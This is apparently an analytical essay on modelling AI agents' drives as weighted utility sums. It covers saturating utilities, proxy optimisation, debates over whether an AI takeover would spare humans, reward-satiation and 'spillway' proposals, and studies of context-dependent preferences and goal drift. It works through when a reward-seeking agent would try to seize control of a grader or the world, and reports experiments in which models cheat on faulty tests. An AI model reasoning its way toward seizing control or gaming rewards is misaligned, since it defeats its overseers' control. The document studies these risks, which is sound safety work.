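Suppose an agent has two drives, one for reward and one for resources such as money and computing power. The reward term rises with the agent's grade but never exceeds 10, because the agent wants nothing beyond a perfect grade. A term that stops growing like this, or nearly stops, is called saturating. Each unit of resources adds 0.001 to the total utility.

If no task in training offers more than 100 units, the resource term never adds more than 0.1 to an option's utility, which matters only when the options are almost tied on reward. At a choice precision of 1, an advantage of 0.1 raises an option's choice share from 50% to 52.5%. A modeller who had seen only these tasks would reasonably call the agent a reward-seeker.

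At 10,000 units, the resource term is worth as much as the best possible grade. Above that, the agent will give up all of its reward to get the resources, even though its weights have not changed.

The outcome is very different if the resource term is 0.001 times the natural logarithm of the number of units. That term reaches 10 only at e^10,000 units, a number with more than 4,300 digits. An agent that owned all of the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe, and counted each as a unit, would gain less than 0.2.

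Other curves are almost identical at training stakes and separate only later:

| Units of resources | Linear: 0.001x | Logarithmic: ln(1 + x/1,000) | Saturating: 1 − e^(−x/1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 100 | 0.100 | 0.095 | 0.095 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 2.4 | 1.0 |
| 1 million | 1,000 | 6.9 | 1.0 |
| 1 billion | 1 million | 13.8 | 1.0 |

The agent with the linear term prefers resources to reward above 10,000 units, the one with the logarithmic term does so above about 22 million, and the one with the saturating term never does. Yet up to 100 units the three terms differ by less than 0.005. At a precision of 1, the modeller would need more than 700,000 choices at 100 units before the linear and logarithmic agents' choice shares differed by two standard errors. The modeller can use small-stakes behaviour to estimate how steeply a term rises at first, but not to determine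 the rest of the curve.

A formula that fits well can also predict badly outside the range of the data it was fitted to. Buchanan and Foster's investment utility subtracts k times the square of the return, so for a risk-free investment it peaks at a return of 1/(2k). With Gemma 4's k of 0.0045, the peak is at 111%, and the formula ranks a guaranteed return of 230% below a return of zero. Gemma presumably would not choose that way. The squared term describes its caution over the portfolios in the study, and nothing in those choices supports extending the term to returns this large.

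There is little direct evidence about how language models' choices respond to very large quantities. Mazeika and colleagues fitted logarithmic curves to models' utilities for different amounts, which suggests diminishing returns, but the amounts were hypothetical. Abels and colleagues varied the environmental stakes in their games only up to twice the range of the players' earnings. Neither study tested choices whose real consequences varied by several orders of magnitude.

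### Tiny chances of enormous outcomes

An agent that maximises expected utility can prefer a very unlikely gain to a certain reward if the gain is large enough. With the linear resource term, a one-in-a-million chance of 100 billion units has an expected utility of 100, so the agent prefers it to a guaranteed perfect grade, which has a utility of 10. A one-in-a-trillion chance of 100 quadrillion units has the same expected utility. However small the probability, some amount of resources is large enough to outweigh the perfect grade.

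Philosophers call this fanaticism, and many regard it as an objection to unbounded utilities. A stranger could persuade a fanatical agent to give up everything it owned by promising a large enough prize, unless the agent's trust in the promise shrank as fast as the prize grew. The modeller's objection is that real systems don't seem to behave this way. If a system ignores extravagant promises even though it gives them a small chance of being true, then either its utility terms are bounded above or it doesn't maximise expected utility.

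An unbounded term can also leave the model with no prediction. Suppose a gamble pays 2,000 units with a probability of 1/2, 4,000 with a probability of 1/4, 8,000 with a probability of 1/8, and so on without end. Each prize adds 1 to the linear agent's expected utility, so the total is infinite. But a one-in-a-trillion chance of playing the gamble also has infinite expected utility, so the model doesn't predict which of the two the agent would choose. This is a version of the St Petersburg paradox. A logarithmic term gives this gamble a finite value, but the problem returns if the prizes grow fast enough.

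The usual response is to cap every term. If the resource term can't exceed 1, a one-in-a-million chance of gaining resources is worth at most one millionth, however large the gain.

A drawback of a ceiling is that it makes the agent extremely cautious near the top. With the saturating term in the table, an agent that has 10,000 units already gets 0.99995 out of a maximum of 1. It would refuse to swap them for a 99.99% chance of a trillion times as much, because that gamble is worth at most 0.9999. If helpfulness had a ceiling, an agent near it would also hardly care whether it helped a million people or a billion.

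Those are reasons for and against building an agent with bounded utilities. Whether an existing system has a ceiling is an empirical question, and the answer can change the predictions enormously. Suppose each of the three agents in the table could try to seize a billion units of resources. Success brings the resources and a perfect grade, failure brings nothing, and not trying brings a perfect grade. An agent makes the attempt if

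p × (10 + value of the resources) > 10,

where p is the probability of success. The linear agent tries if its chance is better than about 1 in 100,000. The logarithmic agent needs a chance above 42%, and the saturating agent needs one above 91%.

### Optimising a utility that leaves something out

A drive that is missing altogether can matter even more than one with an unexpected shape. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, studied a person who cares about several attributes of the world and a robot whose utility includes only some of them. In weighted-sum terms, the robot gives the other attributes a weight of zero. They assume the following:

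- The person's utility is continuous and rises with every attribute.
- The robot's utility, called the proxy, is continuous and rises with every attribute it includes.
- Resources are limited. The total cost of the attributes has a fixed maximum, and raising any attribute raises the cost.
- Each attribute has a lowest possible level.
- The robot eventually raises the proxy as far as it can go.

Their first theorem is that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute omitted from the proxy ends up at its lowest level. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it a little and spend the freed resources on an attribute in the proxy. That would raise the proxy, so the state would not be final.

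This need not leave the person worse off, because the gains on the included attributes might make up for the losses. The second theorem gives a condition under which they can't. Loosely, changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or bad. More exactly, for every level of utility, the possible states that are at least that good must form a closed and bounded set. Then, for any level of utility, fully optimising the proxy leaves the person at or below that level, provided that some omitted attribute can fall far enough. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove the converse, that if the condition fails, this result does not hold for some incomplete proxy.

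Additive utility is part of a simpler set of requirements that together are enough to satisfy the condition, but the theorems don't require it. In this simpler set, the person's utility and the total cost must both be sums with one term for each attribute. The cost of a further unit of any attribute must stay above some positive minimum. The utility gained per unit of cost must never rise as an attribute grows, and must fall towards zero.

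One example is a system that recommends content online. The designer cares equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and measures utility as the sum of their levels. Limited attention and screen space mean that the squares of the levels can't total more than 100. The system's proxy for this sum includes only revenue and engagement quality.

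For example, suppose every attribute has a minimum of zero, revenue and engagement start at 1, and diversity and well-being start at 7. The designer's utility is then 16. As the system shifts resources evenly from the second pair to the first, the designer's utility rises to its maximum of 20, when all four levels are 5. But the proxy is still rising, so the system continues until revenue and engagement are at 7.07 and the other two are at zero, which lowers the designer's utility to 14.1.

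The loss is modest here only because no level can fall below zero. Losses in the theorem can be unlimited only if attributes can become very bad, as when well-being turns into misery.

A designer who watched only the first half of this process would think the proxy was working. In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue that developers can't find the turning point in advance without a mathematical description of the gap between the proxy and what they want. They conclude that general-purpose AI needs a principled limit on optimisation. That conclusion also depends on their judgement that strong optimisation will plausibly become harmful by default, which is less certain than their claim that the turning point is hard to find.

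Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two remedies. If the robot can hold the omitted attributes constant, any gain on a suitable proxy is also a gain for the person. Otherwise the person can revise the proxy at regular intervals, as the designer could do when all four levels reached 5. Revision works if the robot doesn't waste resources and changes the world slowly enough for the person to react.

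### What a small weight protects

The theorems don't cover an attribute that the robot values slightly. We can extend the recommendation example by giving diversity and well-being a small weight in the proxy while revenue and engagement keep a weight of 1:

| Weight on diversity and well-being | Final level of each | Designer's utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 14.1 |
| 0.01 | 0.07 | 14.3 |
| 0.1 | 0.70 | 15.5 |
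| 0.5 | 3.16 | 19.0 |
| 1 | 5.00 | 20.0 |

Even a weight of 0.01 preserves a little diversity and well-being, because resource use depends on the square of each level and the first small amount uses very little. The amount preserved grows as resources increase. If the limit on the squares rose from 100 to 1 million, a weight of 0.01 would keep diversity and well-being at 7.07, slightly above where they started.

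If every unit of every attribute takes the same amount of resources to produce, the small weight has no effect. The system puts its whole budget into revenue and engagement, however large the budget is, just as the agent with two linear terms put all its effort into one task.

Diminishing returns in the system's own utility would restore the protection. If all four terms were logarithmic and the weight on diversity and well-being were 0.01, each of those two would get about 0.5% of any budget. A small weight therefore protects something only if each further gain on the other goals takes more resources, or adds less value, than the last.

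### Would slight concern for humans protect them?

Nate Soares and Paul Christiano, two AI alignment researchers, disagree about how small weights would affect behaviour in the most extreme case, when an AI has taken control of the world. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares argued that an AI indifferent to humans would kill them because it could use the energy in the biosphere, its use of the sun's energy would freeze the Earth, and humans left alone might build a rival AI.

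Christiano replied with a guess that killing everyone would increase the AI's resources by between a trillionth and a billionth. To spare humans, the AI would mainly have to keep the Earth habitable, which might delay its expansion by about a month. Even a tiny preference for human survival would outweigh such a small gain.

Christiano also thinks tiny preferences of this kind are common. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people spend far more than that on preserving the environment and on many other causes. He expects AI systems to have messy preferences too, so he doesn't think we can be confident that they would care nothing about the civilisation that made them. He still put the chance that a takeover would kill billions at around 50%, partly because AIs might fight each other or kill people while seizing power.

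Soares's best argument is that getting a highly capable AI to care about humans even slightly, after it has reflected on its values, is almost as hard as the whole alignment problem. In the discussion under *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*, he said he might pay $5 to satisfy the preferences of every fish. But if the same $5 could satisfy them in a way that eventually taught the fish the meaning of friendship, he would choose that instead, even though the fish might not want it, because it fits better with his other values.

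Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky develop this point in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the online material for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that having some humanlike values is different from having all human values at a low weight. An AI's small preferences would interact, so an AI that wanted to preserve humans would probably also want to change them.

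A table with invented numbers shows where the two arguments meet. Its values are in billionths of the utility the AI could get from using every resource within its reach.

| Option | Concern for humans | Liking for order | Cost in resources | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use the Earth for materials | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Leave humans as they are | 10 | 0 | −1 | 9 |
| Keep humans but make them orderly | 9 | 5 | −1 | 13 |

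Christiano's argument explains why leaving humans alone beats using the Earth for materials. But when one small weight can decide the outcome, other small weights can too, so altering humans could beat leaving them alone, as Soares argues.

Christiano answered that people who want to help someone usually ask what that person wants, and try something else if the person hates the proposed help. If the AI's concern covered only outcomes that humans would accept, the option of altering humans would score 0 on that term and 4 in total, so the AI would leave humans as they are. The disagreement is largely about which outcomes the AI's concern term would score highly. Christiano considers respect for others' preferences fairly natural to value, while Soares and Yudkowsky consider it one narrow target among many ways of caring.

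Another participant doubted that such concern would survive reflection. An AI might decide that existing beings deserve no more consideration than better ones it could create. This would change the weights, which the weighted-sum model doesn't allow. Christiano replied that he didn't expect humans to lose most of their kindness by thinking for longer. Someone else asked why the AI wouldn't have equally small cruel preferences. Christiano accepted that an AI might care about humans in harmful ways and said he was disputing only the claim that it wouldn't care at all.

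It is also unclear whether a drive with a small weight would receive even a small share of resources. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* estimates that keeping humans alive would probably take well under a billionth of an AI's long-run resources, so a very small motivation could be enough. A commenter objected that someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at $0.05, with no particular desire for variety, would buy only peaches, rather than spend 1% of their money on apples. And a billionth of the reachable galaxies might still be a whole galaxy, which is a lot to give up for a slight preference.

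Whether the AI spares humanity can depend on whether the resource term in its utility function is linear or logarithmic. Suppose human survival adds 5 points to the AI's utility but requires giving up a billionth of its resources. With the linear term, an AI that controls 1 trillion units would give up 1,000 of them, worth 1 point, and spare humanity. An AI that controls 10 trillion units would not, because it would have to give up 10,000 units, worth 10 points. With the logarithmic term, losing a billionth of its resources lowers the AI's utility by only about a billionth of a point at either size, so even a far smaller weight on human survival would be enough for the AI to spare humanity.

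*Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* replies that a small motivation means being willing to spend about a billionth of one's resources, not having a fixed preference that a large enough prize can outweigh. This clarifies the claim but doesn't show that an AI's concern would take this form. The commenter thought this form natural for people and for groups that bargain among themselves, but a poor description of agents produced by reinforcement learning.

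Protecting people could also take much more than a billionth of an AI's resources. A month's delay might matter a lot to an impatient AI, and AIs racing one another might lose a large share of their resources by stopping to protect anyone. Taking such exceptions into account, *Notes* puts the chance that a small motivation exists and is enough at about 70%. It still estimates that a takeover would kill half of all people on average, with a 25% chance of extinction. Yudkowsky and Soares, in *So there’s at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, consider it overwhelmingly more likely that the AI would kill everyone. No experiment has tested any of these estimates.

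### Satisfying a reward drive cheaply

Saturation is useful to developers if it applies to a drive they didn't want. A reward-seeker that only wants a perfect grade has little to gain from rebellion if it gets one anyway. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* compares such a drive to hunger, which is compatible with being a good person but can lead almost anyone to steal if they have no other way to eat.

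Developers would first have to find out what payment is enough. They would offer the AI a choice between a guaranteed payment and a gamble with a 99% chance of whatever inexpensive thing it most wants and a 1% chance of a neutral outcome, such as no payment. They would adjust the guaranteed payment until the AI was roughly indifferent between the two. In deployment, the AI would receive that payment after every task unless developers caught it undermining their control. It might also receive a small bonus for good work.

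Rewarding the model could take almost no resources. For some reward-seekers, it might be enough to compute a training update from a perfect reward and never apply the update to the deployed model.

The AI's indifference implies that the payment is worth 0.99 on a scale where the neutral outcome is worth 0 and the best cheap outcome is worth 1. Suppose the AI thinks developers will pay with probability q, and that an attempt to seize control would succeed with probability p. Cooperation is then worth 0.99q and the attempt at most p, so the AI attempts to seize control only if p exceeds 0.99q. If q is 90%, p must exceed about 89%.

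This fails if the reward term has no ceiling, because an agent that controlled the grader could record more reward than developers offer, whatever they offer. Suppose each unit of reward is worth 10 to the agent, however many units it already has, and developers give one unit per task. If the agent could record 1,000 units by taking control of the grader, any chance of success above 0.1% would justify an attempt. Raising the developers' reward to 100 units per task raises that threshold to 10%, but it falls back to 1% if the agent realises that it could record 10,000.

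A drive can also saturate on each task without saturating overall. An agent might want no more than a perfect grade on any one task, but want perfect grades on as many future tasks as possible. Giving it perfect grades on today's tasks would still leave it with a reason to secure control of later ones. Redwood Research likewise treats the desire for reward as hard to satisfy if the AI wants reward as a source of long-term power, or insists on influencing the model that developers deploy.

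When every acceptable option earns the same payment, the agent's other drives determine its choice. This would be good if its next strongest drive were helpfulness. But as Redwood Research points out, if an AI is 90% reward-seeking and 10% ambitious for power, its choices would depend on its ambition once its reward drive was satisfied. The reward drive would still give the AI a reason to avoid any action that might get it caught, since it would then lose the payment.

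Offering the AI a reward also raises practical problems. The AI might not believe that developers will deliver the reward, might overestimate its chance of seizing control, or might work less hard once it had its reward. Training it to work harder might make the original reward insufficient. It might also refuse to reveal what it wants. In an informal trial of the procedure, Claude Opus 4.6 mostly denied having preferences of this kind.

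Developers could instead try to build a drive they know how to satisfy. Redwood Research's *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation* suggests giving a model a harmless desire for a high score before reinforcement learning begins. If flawed training then rewards cheating, it may strengthen this desire rather than a more dangerous one. During deployment, developers would satisfy the desire by guaranteeing a high score.

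*Early-stage empirical work on “spillway motivations”* reports a first test on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers trained the model on synthetic documents about a fictional AI called PRISM-4, which mildly prefers a score of 1 and gains nothing from a higher one. They then showed the model 200 coding examples in which PRISM-4 was told that its desire was unsatisfied and cheated to get the score. Finally, they trained the model with reinforcement learning on problems that each included a faulty test, so that only cheating earned the full reward.

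When the researchers told the model that its score on new problems would be 1 whatever it did, it cheated about 10% of the time. Without the 200 examples, it cheated about 100% of the time even with this guarantee, so learning about the score drive from documents wasn't enough.

A weighted sum predicts the low rate if the score term is saturated, because both options then get about the same value from that term and a preference for honest work decides between them. But the model may have learned a simpler rule, to cheat when the prompt describes its desire as unsatisfied. None of the 200 examples showed a satisfied model working honestly, though at least one included a remark that PRISM-4 would write a correct solution if satisfied. The examples also involved the same kind of cheating as the later training, and the evaluation used only ten problems.

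One result fits the simpler rule better. When the researchers told the model that its desire was unsatisfied, it cheated even on simple tasks with correct tests. An honest solution would have earned the full score on those tasks, so a model that valued both the score and honest work would have had no reason to cheat.

The modeller could test for saturation by guaranteeing part of the score and making the rest depend on passing every test. If the score term rises steadily up to 1 and then stops, the model should cheat less as the guaranteed part grows from 0 to 1. If the guarantee is 1 and passing every test raises the score to 1.5, the extra half point should give the model no reason to cheat. If the model cheats to get it, its drive for score doesn't saturate at 1.

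## Testing whether one set of weights holds across situations

The most direct way to test whether an agent's weights are fixed is to fit them in one setting and use them to predict its choices in another.

The corporation Kokotajlo describes, which maximises profit unless a disaster strikes next door, would fail this test. A modeller who studied it during the disaster would find a huge weight on relief and wrongly predict generous donations to relief abroad all year round, while one who studied it in an ordinary year would find a weight near zero and predict that it would ignore the disaster next door.

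The corporation passes up some cheap chances to do good, such as planning for the next local disaster. This makes it harder to defend the weighted sum by arguing that a nearby disaster is an unusually cheap chance to do good, so the scores differ while the weights stay the same.

Kokotajlo also describes a person who volunteers with an activist group, works for a company, and adopts the goals of whichever group they are with. At work, this person overlooks a way for the company to help the cause at little cost to its profits. At activist meetings, they never think to ask for feedback on the advertising campaign they are designing for the company. Someone who balanced the two sets of goals would look for such opportunities in both places.

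### Two checks for an AI agent

These examples suggest checking whether an AI agent takes win-win options in every situation. Suppose a coding agent can finish a repair in two ways that pass the same tests and earn the same grade, but one also backs up the user's data. If the backup is worth 2 points to the agent and the agent's choice precision is 1, the weighted-sum model predicts that it will choose the backup 88% of the time, whether the task looks like a graded exercise or a casual request. An if-else agent that is currently pursuing its grade has no reason to prefer either version, so it should choose the backup about half the time.

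An agent might also skip the backup because it doesn't realise that the user would benefit. To check this, the modeller can ask a fresh copy which version is better for the user. If the copy answers correctly in both settings but the agent makes the backup in only one, ignorance is a less likely explanation.

The other check is whether a drive still influences choices when the prompt doesn't call attention to it. If the prompt for the original choice between the honest fix and the hard-coded answers ends with "Consider the user's interests," an agent with weights of 1 on user benefit, 5 on tests and 10 on reward writes the honest fix 73% of the time. The modeller then deletes that sentence but keeps every fact about the options. If the share falls to 12%, the weight on user benefit appears to have halved. Halving it cuts the honest fix's advantage on user benefit from 6 points to 3, while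 the hard-coded answers keep their 5-point advantage on the other drives, so the honest fix goes from leading by 1 point to trailing by 2. Lower precision alone can't explain this fall, because it would move the share toward 50% but not below it.

The wording of the reminder matters. The agent might infer from "The user depends on this program" that a broken program would do more harm than it had assumed, which would change a score. "Consider the user's interests" adds no such fact, but the agent may read it as an instruction. The modeller should try several reminders, including some about other drives.

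### Four models of the same choices

The weighted sum has other alternatives besides the if-else model. An agent might rule out forbidden options and then choose the remaining one that best satisfies a single drive. Or its drives might act like parties to a negotiation. In John Nash's solution to the bargaining problem, the parties agree on the option with the largest product of gains, with each gain measured from what that party would get if the talks failed.

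To compare the four models, suppose an agent has two drives, user benefit and grade, each scored from 0 to 10. The models are as follows:

- Weighted sum: add the two scores with equal weights.
- If-else: take the better grade, unless the prompt says to put the user first, in which case take the greater user benefit.
- Screening: reject any option with a user benefit below 3, then take the best grade.
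- Bargaining: take the largest product of gains over handing in nothing, which gives a user benefit of 2 and a grade of 2.

Each situation in the table offers one option that is better for the user and one that earns a better grade. The numbers in brackets are user benefit and grade, and the last four columns show which option each model predicts.

| Situation | Better for user | Better grade | Weighted sum | If-else | Screening | Bargaining |
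|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap favour | (8, 7) | (4, 8) | User | Grade | Grade | User |
| Cheap favour, and the prompt puts the user first | (8, 7) | (4, 8) | User | User | Grade | User |
| Tempting grade | (4, 5) | (2, 10) | Grade | Grade | User | User |
| Close trade-off | (8, 5) | (5, 7) | User | Grade | Grade | User |
| Close trade-off, but handing in nothing now earns a grade of 4 | (8, 5) | (5, 7) | User | Grade | Grade | Grade |

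In the case where a favour lowers the grade only slightly, the agent can give up one point of grade to gain 4 points of user benefit. The weighted-sum agent makes this trade with or without a reminder, while the if-else agent makes it only with one. The screening agent never makes it, because both options are above its minimum.

The tempting grade wins under the weighted sum, 12 to 9. The screening agent rejects it because the user benefit is too low. The bargaining agent rejects it because the user would gain nothing from it, which makes the product zero.

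Only the bargaining agent responds when the grade for handing in nothing rises. At first the products are 6 × 3 = 18 for the user's option and 3 × 5 = 15 for the other. When that grade rises to 4, they become 6 × 1 = 6 and 3 × 3 = 9, so the agent switches to the other option even though neither option has changed.

An additive utility with curved terms can reproduce some of this behaviour. It can copy the screening agent if its term for user benefit is flat above 3 and drops by 1,000 points below it. It can also copy the bargaining agent as long as the fallback stays the same, because taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. But no additive utility with fixed terms can copy the if-else agent's response to the reminder or the bargaining agent's response to the new fallback, because in both cases the agent's choice changes while the options' scores stay the same.

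Gambles can also help identify bargaining. Suppose one option scores (10, 2) and the other (2, 10), with the original fallback of (2, 2). Each option gives one drive no gain, so the product of the gains is zero for both. A coin flip between them gives each drive an expected gain of 4. If the drives bargain over expected gains, the coin flip's product is 16, so the agent prefers it to both options. An agent that maximises expected utility never does, because the coin flip's expected utility is the average of the two options' utilities.

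Kokotajlo thinks a version of screening often describes companies with a humanitarian mission and people who see themselves as altruists. They discard options that obviously conflict with their principles, then choose whichever remaining option brings the most profit, status or power. Options whose conflict with the principles is debatable therefore survive. A modeller could test for this by keeping the harm to the user constant and varying how easily the agent could explain the harm away. A weighted-sum agent that understands the harm should respond the same way each time, provided its chance of getting caught also stays constant.

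### Why the weights can't vary freely

A modeller whose predictions fail in a new setting can always say that the weights changed. If the modeller may choose a new reward weight for every situation, the weighted sum can fit the AI model's behaviour whether it writes an honest fix or hard-codes the answers.

If the weights can change between situations, the model excludes only options that no positive weights could select, such as one that is worse than another on every drive. It also includes the if-else model as a special case, with all the weight on the grade in some situations and all of it on user benefit in the others. Letting the modeller choose the scores freely causes the same problem, since the modeller could always say that the agent saw more benefit in whatever it chose. A weighted sum that can be adjusted to fit every result doesn't predict anything about the trade-offs it is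 supposed to explain.

Weights can still depend on context if the modeller states the rule in advance. For example, the weight on reward might be 10 when a task includes tests and 3 when it doesn't. With three drives and precision fixed at 1, fitting the weights separately in each of 20 situations takes 60 numbers, while a rule that divides the situations into two kinds takes at most 6. Unlike the separately fitted weights, the rule also gives a prediction for a twenty-first situation.

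To test for a change in weights, a modeller can fit three versions of the model to choices from several settings:

1. The same weights and the same precision in every setting.
2. The same weights, with a separate precision for each setting.
3. Separate weights for each setting.

If the third version predicts new choices no better than the second, one set of weights is enough. The modeller should also randomly split the choices from a single setting in half and fit each half, to see how much the weights differ by chance. The settings must differ enough to test the model, because weights may carry over between similar tasks, as they partly did between the games that Abels and colleagues studied, and still change in a different kind of work.

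### Fitted utilities in five contexts

In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) fitted utilities separately in five contexts. They asked five language models to choose between two outcomes at a time, either with no surrounding task or while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script. The models could reason briefly before answering. The 50 outcomes came from six domains: human life, money, animals, world events, the powers of AI systems, and the model's own fate.

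Each model answered every pair 20 times in each context, 10 times in each order. The researchers then fitted a separate Thurstone model for each context, as Mazeika and colleagues did for bare questions, and set the utility of "no change" to zero in each one.

The overall rankings were very stable, with an average correlation of 0.96 between a model's rankings in two contexts (1 means an identical order). A modeller who only wants to know whether a model prefers saving a life to receiving money could therefore use utilities from any of the contexts.

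The finer details were less stable. On average, 61% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least one pair of contexts. For each pair of outcomes, the researchers also calculated the exchange rate (the ratio of their utilities) in all five contexts and divided the highest rate by the lowest.

| Model | Outcomes that changed rank significantly | Highest exchange rate ÷ lowest, median pair |
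|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44% | 1.69 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 60% | 2.15 |
| Qwen3 30B | 70% | 2.33 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 60% | 2.49 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70% | 3.68 |

The average of the five medians is 2.47. A difference of that size could easily change what the agent does in the coding example. If the weight on reward were 10 in one context and 24.7 in another, the agent would write the honest fix in the first and hard-code the answers in the second.

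The rankings of Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most sensitive model, are an example of such a shift. Seven of the outcomes each prevented one death in a different world region, and another prevented a change to an AI's values. In the school essay context, Claude ranked protecting the AI's values above preventing a death for six of the seven regions. It did so for two regions in the video script context and for none in the other three contexts.

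#### How much of the shift is noise?

Estimates would vary somewhat between contexts by chance, and the ratio of the highest of five estimates to the lowest exaggerates this variation. But chance alone would produce a typical ratio of 2.47 only if each estimate had an error of roughly 40%. Errors that large seem unlikely for most outcomes, because every outcome appeared in 980 votes per context.

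Averaged across models, the exchange rates for the top tenth of outcome pairs shifted at least 22-fold. These extreme ratios are less trustworthy because an exchange rate is very sensitive to small changes when one outcome has a utility near zero. If that utility is 0.02 in one context and 0.2 in another, the exchange rate changes tenfold although the utility has changed by only 0.18.

In a separate experiment, Trhlik and colleagues had models rank 15 countries on six traits, such as culture and life expectancy. For Llama 3.3 70B, changing the context produced significant differences in 37% of comparisons, against 10% for paraphrasing the question and 5% for changing the sampling temperature, which controls randomness. This is good evidence that context affects preferences more than rewording does, but the experiment covered only country rankings and didn't measure the noise in the exchange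 rates.

All five models also shifted in the same directions, toward countries in the Global South when writing a video script and toward the Global North when they had no surrounding task. Having no surrounding task is therefore itself a context, and utilities fitted to questions asked that way, as in the study by Mazeika and colleagues, may not apply in other contexts.

Rankings of world events, including nuclear war, were the most stable, while those of animals, human lives and the AI's own fate changed more. This fits Kokotajlo's suggestion that an agent's goals may be coherent only within a normal range of situations. He compares this to students who agree about everyday matters but argue over strange thought experiments in a philosophy class, where a student's answer might depend on a film they saw the day before. Few users ask a model to weigh lives in one region against lives in another,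 so training may have done little to make its answer stable.

### Did the weights change or the scores?

The results don't yet refute fixed weights. A model writing a Reddit post may choose whatever it thinks suits the post. Its helpfulness term would then score the same outcome differently in each context, while the weight on helpfulness stayed the same. Trhlik and colleagues acknowledge that they can't distinguish a change in preferences from a change in what the model thinks the user expects. To separate the two, a researcher could keep the writing task but tell the model that its choice won't appear in the text and that the user has no preference.

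Shopping decisions raise the same question. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) compares prompts that present a purchase as a pleasure with prompts that present it as practical. On average, models were more than twice as likely to choose the premium option when the prompt presented the purchase as a pleasure.

The size of the effect depended on the cue. Describing the purchase as a special treat instead of a normal purchase raised the rate of premium choices by 248%. That cue is evidence of what the shopper wants, so a helpful model with fixed weights should respond to it. Paying by gift card instead of from a checking account raised the rate by only 36%. The source of the money changes neither the products nor their prices, so this smaller effect is harder to explain without a change in weights, unless the model infers that people with gift cards want to treat themselves.

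Evidence from everyday dilemmas is similarly mixed. In *Growth First, Care Second?*, Chen, Choi and colleagues (2026) asked three models to choose between the two options in each of 5,728 dilemmas from four Reddit advice forums. They used GPT-4o to identify the main value behind each option and grouped these values into four broad ones, including growth, security and connection with others.

All three models favoured growth over connection in all four forums, and the difference was statistically significant in 11 of the 12 model-forum combinations. Fixed weights would produce this kind of consistent ordering. But security won more often, and growth less often, in the women's advice forum than in the careers forum.

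Neither finding measures a weight, because the amounts at stake differed. Security might mean safety from a violent partner in one forum and a steady salary in another. An agent with fixed weights would choose security more often in the first forum. To test for a change in weights, the researchers would need to score how much of each value an option offers. They also assigned only one value to each option. They recognise that this is a simplification, since a new job may offer both growth and security.

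The scores themselves may sometimes be unreliable. A model that wants to help a user has to estimate what the user would like. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) asked six models for numerical judgements of a person's preferences among flights, apartments and hotels, such as how much the person would pay. No single utility function could closely reproduce a model's answers. These are judgements about someone else, so they aren't evidence about the model's own drives. But if an agent estimates user benefit inconsistently, its weight on helpfulness may appear to change when only the estimate has changed.

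### When earlier conduct changes the goal

An agent's weights could also depend on its own history. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Inherited Goal Drift*, using a simulated investment fund. Each agent was instructed either to maximise profit or to minimise emissions in its system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions. Stakeholders then sent messages pressing it toward the other goal.

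Nearly all the newer models kept to the profit goal for 30 rounds. They were then tested taking over from GPT-4o-mini, an older model that had drifted from the same goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which hadn't drifted when they started afresh, continued in GPT-4o-mini's direction. The instructions and the kind of pressure were the same, so the agents' weights seem to have depended on the history. Alternatively, the agents may have inferred from the record that the fund had accepted the new strategy, which would be a change in belief rather than in weights.

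Two of the other tests show how hard it is to use a weight from one setting in another. In the first test, the system prompt set the profit goal and a user message set the emissions goal. In the second, an agent pursued profit for 15 rounds, and then the researchers rewrote the system prompt to set the emissions goal. The table shows which goal each model usually followed.

| Model | User message contradicts the system prompt | System prompt changes after 15 rounds |
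|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini | Profit, as the system prompt says | Emissions, as the new system prompt says |
| Qwen3-235B | Profit, as the system prompt says | Profit, as before |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Emissions, as the user says | Emissions, as the new system prompt says |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (standard) | Emissions, as the user says | Profit, as before |

Suppose a modeller used the first test to estimate how much weight each agent puts on obeying the system prompt. The estimate would be high for Qwen and low for Gemini, so the modeller would expect Qwen to adopt the new goal in the second test more readily than Gemini, but the opposite happened. Menon and colleagues likewise conclude that obedience to the system prompt poorly predicts resistance to drift.

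A weighted sum with more terms could still fit the table. Qwen chose profit both times and Gemini chose emissions both times, so each might lean toward one goal. Such a lean doesn't explain Claude's choices, but Claude might put more weight on the user's message and on continuing its earlier strategy than on the system prompt. With only two results per model and several possible terms, these explanations are almost as unconstrained as free weights. They become useful only if they predict a further result. For example, if Gemini leans toward low emissions, it should be less likely to switch when the researchers swap the two goals.

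When the system prompt changed, agents almost always followed one goal completely. These all-or-nothing choices are consistent with both an if-else rule and a weighted sum with linear terms. An agent that obeys an instruction to minimise emissions also has no reason to hold back some of the fund for profit.

*Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) provides some evidence of a drive that persists despite contrary instructions. In its experiments, coding agents had to add features to software while obeying a constraint in the system prompt. They were much more likely to break a constraint that opposed security or privacy than one that supported either. A lasting drive for security would explain this asymmetry. However, pressure from the environment and the length of the accumulated context also affected how often agents broke the constraints, so the drive may affect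 behavior only when something triggers it.

### Preferences that don't become effort

In the studies so far, the models mostly chose between options. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether utilities fitted to choices also predict how well a model performs. They first had seven models choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving people of different nationalities or adopting different policies. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of the held-out choices.

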